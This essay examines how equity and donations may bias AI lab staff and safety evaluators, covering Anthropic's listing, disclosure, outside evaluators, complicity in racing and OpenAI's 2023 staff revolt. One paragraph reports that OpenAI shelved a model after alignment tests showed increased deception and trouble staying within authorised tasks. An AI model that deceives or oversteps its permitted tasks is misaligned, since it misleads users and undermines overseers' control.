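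Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI developers were gambling with people's lives. He had worked there for four months and gave up equity that, according to Axios' *Scoop*, would have begun to vest after six. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later.

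*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company did not yet have a plan. He said this while still an employee, when the company was about to go public. His reply is good evidence that lab staff can say things that might hurt their employer's share price. But one remark did little to threaten the listing, whereas a decision to stop releasing models could have destroyed most of the company's value.

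*Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted that he wouldn't be happy. The question may put off some people who care only about money, but it is easy to prepare for, and some applicants spend more than $4,000 on interview coaching. Candidates also answer it before they own any shares.

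The most relevant case is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the company did so because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up revenue from a finished model while its competitors kept releasing theirs, so equity doesn't make caution impossible.

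The sacrifice was limited, however. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and a model that deceives customers could have hurt the company more than a delay. Outsiders are also more likely to hear about models that a lab shelves than about close decisions that ended in a release. Bias would do the most harm in those close decisions, where the evidence allows either answer.

### Whether money has changed the safety field

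In May 2026, six months before the listing, the prospect of Anthropic money was already affecting people who had never worked there. Abraham Rowe wrote in *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (2026) that the mood in effective altruism reminded him of the period before FTX collapsed. He was leaving his job to start a charity with a narrow focus, and felt constant pressure to take a better-paid position closer to power. He wrote that many people he knew were spending more time trying to influence Anthropic staff than working out how to do good. He worried that people in the movement were starting to mistake what was lucrative and exciting for what was most useful, though he didn't accuse Anthropic of fraud and thought the new money would probably do good overall.

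Readers then argued over whether there was good evidence that money had corrupted anyone. Nick Laing, who works in global health in Uganda, complained that the movement gives too little weight to conflicts of interest. Ben West replied that he knew of few convincing examples of such corruption. In his view, OpenAI's cofounder Greg Brockman had wanted to make a profit from the start, and others who moved from safety to building more capable AI had held unusual views before any money was involved. Another commenter, calebp, answered that intelligent people corrupted by money would still give thoughtful reasons for their choices, so West's standard of proof would miss most cases.

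If good reasons can count as a sign that equity has corrupted someone's judgment, no one can show that their judgment is sound, but corruption would almost never be detected if the only evidence accepted were a confession or an obviously bad argument. What a person wrote before joining a lab would be better evidence. Carlsmith, for example, published detailed estimates of AI risk before he had any Anthropic shares, so readers can check whether his later views drift towards the company's. A change might still come from what he learned at work, so it would help to compare him with well-informed researchers who never took equity.

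West also said that people who regret working on AI capabilities usually describe a different problem. They knew they disagreed with their leaders but thought leaving would be worse. If he is right, labs' critics might achieve more by creating good jobs for people who want to leave than by trying to detect bias in those who stay.

Organisations that monitor labs could develop a similar conflict of interest if they depend on donations from lab staff, even when no donor demands a favourable report. Employees who think Anthropic is a force for good will tend to fund groups whose work fits that belief, so groups that call for the company to stop may grow more slowly. Other groups may soften their criticism to keep their funding. Drug companies create the same concern when they fund research on their own products, even if the researchers are honest.

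The sums could be large enough for this to matter. If a tenth of the employee and matching money from Anthropic shares went to technical AI safety over ten years, the yearly amount would be more than four times what Coefficient Giving's technical safety team handled in 2025. But governments and other foundations also fund safety work. Anthropic's staff don't all agree, and some may deliberately support the company's critics.

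One critic of the arrangement has suggested how to test the worry over five years. It would look justified if Anthropic wealth came to provide more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits, and if groups that recommend binding limits on labs grew more slowly than the rest. It would look mistaken if most of the funding came from outside the industry and safety groups' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic. The share of funding will be fairly easy to measure, but slow growth is harder to interpret, since it could mean that donors dislike a group's conclusions or that its work is poor.

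### Possible remedies

Paying safety evaluators in cash instead of equity would remove their most direct incentive to understate risks, but they would still have colleagues they like and a job they could lose. They could also buy the company's shares, so a lab would need to restrict their investments. The executives who decide on releases have the same conflict of interest, so cash pay works best if the lab commits in advance to what it will do when evaluators find a serious danger.

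The lawsuit experiment suggests an easier step, which is for evaluators to write down the strongest evidence that a model is unsafe before they approve its release. Babcock and colleagues found that a similar exercise removed most of the gap between the two sides, whereas a warning about bias had no effect. But they tested it on students in a simulated case, and lab staff under deadline pressure could turn the exercise into a formality.

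Disclosure is more common. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaker that became Coefficient Giving and later joined Anthropic, is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. He has often opened meetings by mentioning this conflict of interest, and he says publicly that she owns a significant stake, but not how large it is. This alerts readers to possible bias, but they still have to guess how much to discount his views. Laing found Karnofsky's defence of Anthropic's weakened safety commitments less convincing than his usual work, but a reader can't tell whether the conflict explains that.

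Disclosure can also backfire. According to James R. Martin's summary of an article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, people can't accurately adjust for a disclosed conflict of interest, and disclosing it could make auditors more biased. One explanation is that advisers feel free to exaggerate once they have warned people. Daylian Cain, who studied the problem with Loewenstein and Moore, covers many other shortcomings of disclosure in his dissertation.

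Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the main funders of Coefficient Giving, went further and moved their early stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit. They can no longer get richer from it, so this removes the personal conflict more fully than a revocable pledge would. But the stake's value still affects how much they can give away, so, like an employee who has pledged shares, they have an altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed.

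Outside evaluators can avoid holding equity. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. That month METR reviewed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR thought the claim was probably right, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An employee with shares could have made the same criticism, but readers would have had more reason to suspect omissions.

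Outside evaluators still depend on labs for access, and some may hope to work at one later. They also need funding, and if they accept donations from Anthropic's staff, the value of the company's shares will affect their budgets. They can refuse that money only if governments or other donors replace it.

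## Whether taking the job makes one complicit in racing

Someone with perfect judgment could still do harm just by working at an AI lab. Critics argue that people who join a lab share responsibility for racing, or developing AI faster or with less care because competitors might get there first. They say the work speeds up dangerous AI, respected people who join make the company look more trustworthy than it is, and equity gives the whole staff a reason not to stop.

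This criticism applies most strongly to people who take the job for the money. A safety researcher can defend the job by pointing to the research, but someone who improves a lab's products in order to donate needs the donations to make up for any harm the products do.

### Speeding up dangerous AI

One critic tells every software engineer who asks to refuse a lab job. The critic argues that labs mainly produce research that makes models more capable, and that none is on track to control machines smarter than people, so helping them brings extinction closer whatever the employee intends. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller judges AI staff more harshly than tobacco workers, because tobacco kills about 8 million people a year and superintelligent AI could kill all 8 billion people on Earth. He thinks lab staff feel morally superior mainly because society hasn't yet stigmatised their industry.

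Miller was answering an Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable. The employee believed this work reduced the risk of extinction overall, but saw about a 25% chance that it was a horrible mistake. The employee agreed that someone who shared Miller's beliefs about AI would show worse character by taking a typical lab job than by working for a tobacco company. But most lab staff don't share those beliefs, and the employee thought negligence or wilful ignorance described their failing better than evil. This helps settle how much lab staff are to blame, but not whether their work does harm.

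Safety jobs may be an exception. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a charity that gives career advice, argues that people who study how to control models, or who protect them from theft, can reduce risk even at a company that increases it overall. But safety work can speed up AI development. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI safer. It trains a model towards answers that people prefer, which also helped make chatbots good enough to sell. Safety jobs can also disappear. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified in May 2026 that she left after the company decided to dissolve her team, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

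A more careful frontier lab might also reduce risk by setting an example. 80,000 Hours suggests that Anthropic's 2023 safety policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organiser, thinks Anthropic's founders did far more to speed AI up. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. Most of Anthropic's seven cofounders also worked on a 2020 paper showing that language models improve predictably as their size, data and computing power increase. Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

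Amodei's team expected other companies to build such models soon anyway. Ellen disputes this, citing the journalist Karen Hao, who found that Google's leaders refused to pool their computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. Chinese companies also held back until ChatGPT proved that such models could make money. Ellen's essay is openly one-sided and the estimate of a few years is a guess, but Hao's history is good evidence that the pioneers weren't easy to replace. That history matters less for someone who joins today, when several rich companies are already competing to build the same thing.

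### Lending the company approval

Wei Dai, a computer scientist whose proposal for digital money preceded Bitcoin, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, which valued the company at $1 billion. He didn't want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea, or that its leaders would be careful enough. He also didn't want to become biased in its favour. At the listing price, $100,000 invested in that round would have been worth $150 million before dilution.

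Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype who funds AI safety work, agreed to invest in Anthropic. He argues that its founders could easily have raised the money from ordinary venture capitalists, who wouldn't have spent the profits on safety. His donations grow with his wealth, and he expects them to matter most if AI advances quickly, which is the mission-hedging argument. He concedes that the criticism is fair if the question is what policy all investors like him should follow, and that safety-minded backers may have helped Anthropic recruit. Still, he doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had refused.

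Critics reply that many of Anthropic's early staff joined because people they trusted on safety seemed to endorse it. If so, Tallinn's endorsement may have mattered more than his money. His defence is also weaker for an employee than for an investor, because good engineers are harder to replace than money, which is why labs pay them enormous sums.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith explained his reservations to try to limit the signal that joining would send. He wrote that no private company should be able to impose the risk of building superintelligence on every living person. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build it today is that someone else may build it anyway. He joined, and accepted equity, because he thought he might do the most good there. He believes Anthropic's ability to share evidence of danger and support regulation probably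 outweighs its contribution to racing. But he is wary of any hope that relies on the company accepting crippling commercial losses.

Carlsmith also thinks it can be right to join a company that does more harm than good. By default, a new employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing, but a particular job can push in a better direction. He supports the moral part of this claim mainly with his intuition about people he knows, such as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, so readers who lack that intuition have little reason to agree. His argument also covers only jobs that do good in themselves, so it doesn't support taking an ordinary engineering job for the shares.

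### Would someone else do the work anyway?

80,000 Hours rejects the common excuse that if one person turns down a harmful lab job, the company will hire someone else. A job offer suggests that the company expects this person to do the work better than the next candidate, and if the work is harmful, doing it better causes more harm. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that labs are short of talent, so an extra applicant may increase the total work done.

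80,000 Hours' overall advice, last substantially updated in August 2024, is "it's complicated". The charity recommends some safety, policy and security jobs, but advises against jobs that mainly speed up AI unless people strongly trust the company. Money plays a small part in this advice. 80,000 Hours lists high pay as an advantage and mentions that staff could donate a lot of it, but warns that pay can distort people's thinking and make it hard to leave. It doesn't present donations as a reason to take an otherwise harmful job.

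A person who wants to make that case has to compare two differences. The first is between their donations and those of the person the lab would otherwise have hired. The second is between how fast AI advances with them in the job and how fast it would advance without them. The job does more good than harm if

g × (D − D₀) > h × (s + r).

Here D is what the employee donates, including any company match, D₀ is what the next candidate would have donated, and g is the good done by each dollar. The speed-up s is how much sooner dangerous AI arrives because the lab hired this person instead of the next candidate, r is any further speed-up from the hire helping the lab recruit others or expand its staff, and h is the harm done by each unit of time lost.

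Suppose Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees together bring AGI forward by one year, a figure invented for illustration. The average employee then accounts for about 100 minutes of that year, and someone 10% more productive than the candidate who would otherwise be hired adds about 10 minutes.

A new employee with a $200,000 award can direct up to $100,000 to charity, including the match. Half the staff take part, so if they all pledge the maximum, the person who would otherwise be hired would have given $50,000 on average. A new employee who gives the full $100,000 therefore adds $50,000 in donations and 10 minutes of speed-up. At that rate, a year of speed-up comes with $2.65 billion in extra donations, so the job is worth taking only if those donations do more good than the speed-up does harm.

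If the new employee adds to the workforce instead of replacing someone, the full 100 minutes and the full $100,000 both count. A year of speed-up then comes with only $530 million, which makes the job five times harder to justify.

The harm of losing a year is even less certain. If losing a year raised the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would cause about 80 million expected deaths among people alive today. For the job to break even in the first version of the example, the donations would have to save a life for every $33, but even very effective health charities need thousands of dollars to save one. At $5,000 a life, the job would break even only if the lost year raised the risk by about 1 in 15,000.

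But faster progress could also save lives. Roughly 65 million people die each year, so if AGI soon prevented most deaths, getting it a year earlier might save nearly as many people as that extra risk would be expected to kill. Anyone who also counts future generations will consider extinction far worse. Donations to AI safety might do much more good per dollar than donations to health charities, but nobody has measured how much safety donations reduce the risk, or how much one employee speeds up AI. Employees can estimate their own donations fairly well, but little else in the formula. And if a careful lab makes the world safer, its staff don't need donations to justify their work.

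The sum also treats each person's choice separately. If hundreds of safety-minded engineers each assume that someone else would take the job, they may all join, leaving the lab with a much stronger workforce than if they had all refused. Tallinn's concession about policies applies here too. Wei Dai himself doubts that different people's decisions are linked closely enough for one person's refusal to imply that others will refuse too, and relies mostly on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics.

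### Paying for harm with donations

Some people would reject the bargain even if its benefits clearly outweighed its harms. They think it is wrong to endanger people without their consent, and that helping someone else doesn't make it right. If a factory owner poisons one town's water and pays for a hospital in another, the people in the first town still have a legitimate complaint. By the same reasoning, an engineer who thinks the work could kill everyone can't justify it by funding malaria prevention.

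Donations that reduce the danger from AI are harder to dismiss, because if they lower the risk by more than the job raises it, the people whom the engineer endangers are safer overall. But the lab benefits from the engineer's work immediately, while the donation may take years to arrive and may not reduce the risk. Some would still object that a person shouldn't take part in something gravely wrong even to prevent more of it.

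80,000 Hours sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work oneself, even if someone else would do it otherwise, but it leaves open that some harmful jobs may be justified if they serve a greater good.

### A shared stake in not stopping

Greg Colbourn, an effective altruist who wants to halt AGI development, argues that AI safety donors should sell their AI shares. He compares these donors to climate donors who invest in oil, and suspects that some would support a pause only after their shares had risen another tenfold. He thinks even shares held in a donor-advised fund would bias them.

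Another participant replied that selling could be very expensive. If AI companies grew from 5% to 50% of the stock market, their shares would outperform a fund that tracks the whole market by about ten times. Colbourn answered that the money would be useless if AI killed everyone before donors could spend it. Selling shares would weaken lab staff's financial reason to oppose a pause, but it wouldn't slow the lab while they kept working there.

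OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how much pressure employees can put on a lab's board. On Friday, November 17, the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman was back as chief executive by late Tuesday, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

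The staff had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the tender offer was in its final stages. *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman, but Thrive kept preparing the purchase on the assumption that he could return, according to *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* (South China Morning Post). Shontell also understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft the letter.

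Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale was back on track after his return, and that investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, or possibly more. If the 770 employees had sold $1 billion of stock in equal amounts, each would have received about $1.3 million.

Employees also had other reasons to sign. In the letter, they complained that the board hadn't clearly explained the firing. According to PYMNTS, they also said Microsoft had told them it would offer them all jobs. That made it less risky to threaten to leave. Tasha McCauley, one of those directors, later testified that the board had heard Altman and his cofounder Greg Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". Ilya Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, testified that he signed to try to save the company from destruction (Ortutay and O'Brien,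 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

Some people may have signed because their colleagues did. Wccftech, citing Business Insider, reported that some staff felt pressure to sign and that a former employee called the threat to join Microsoft a bluff. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who refused to sign, also described this pressure. Zvi, in *OpenAI #8*, noted that many of those who didn't sign had left within six months, and inferred that others had probably signed to protect themselves.

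Money, loyalty, fear for the company and pressure from colleagues all gave staff reasons to sign, so the 97% figure can't show how much equity mattered. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* quotes OpenAI's summary of a law firm's review, which found that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not over product safety or the pace of development. The revolt is therefore weak evidence that staff would resist a decision made for safety. It is much better evidence that a board with the legal power to remove a chief executive may be unable to use it when almost everyone threatens to leave.

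At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint most of the board, but those directors might face the same threat if they tried to halt development. Anthropic's staff have far more money at stake than OpenAI's did in 2023. The shares now trade publicly, so a leadership dispute couldn't cancel the staff's only chance to sell. But a halt before the lock-up ends could destroy much of their wealth while they still couldn't sell most of their shares.

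Employees can also use their power to make a company more careful. According to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, OpenAI staff who raised concerns about the company's political activities won clarifications and commitments. Raising those concerns put little of their wealth at risk, but demanding that the company stop developing more powerful models could cost them most of it.
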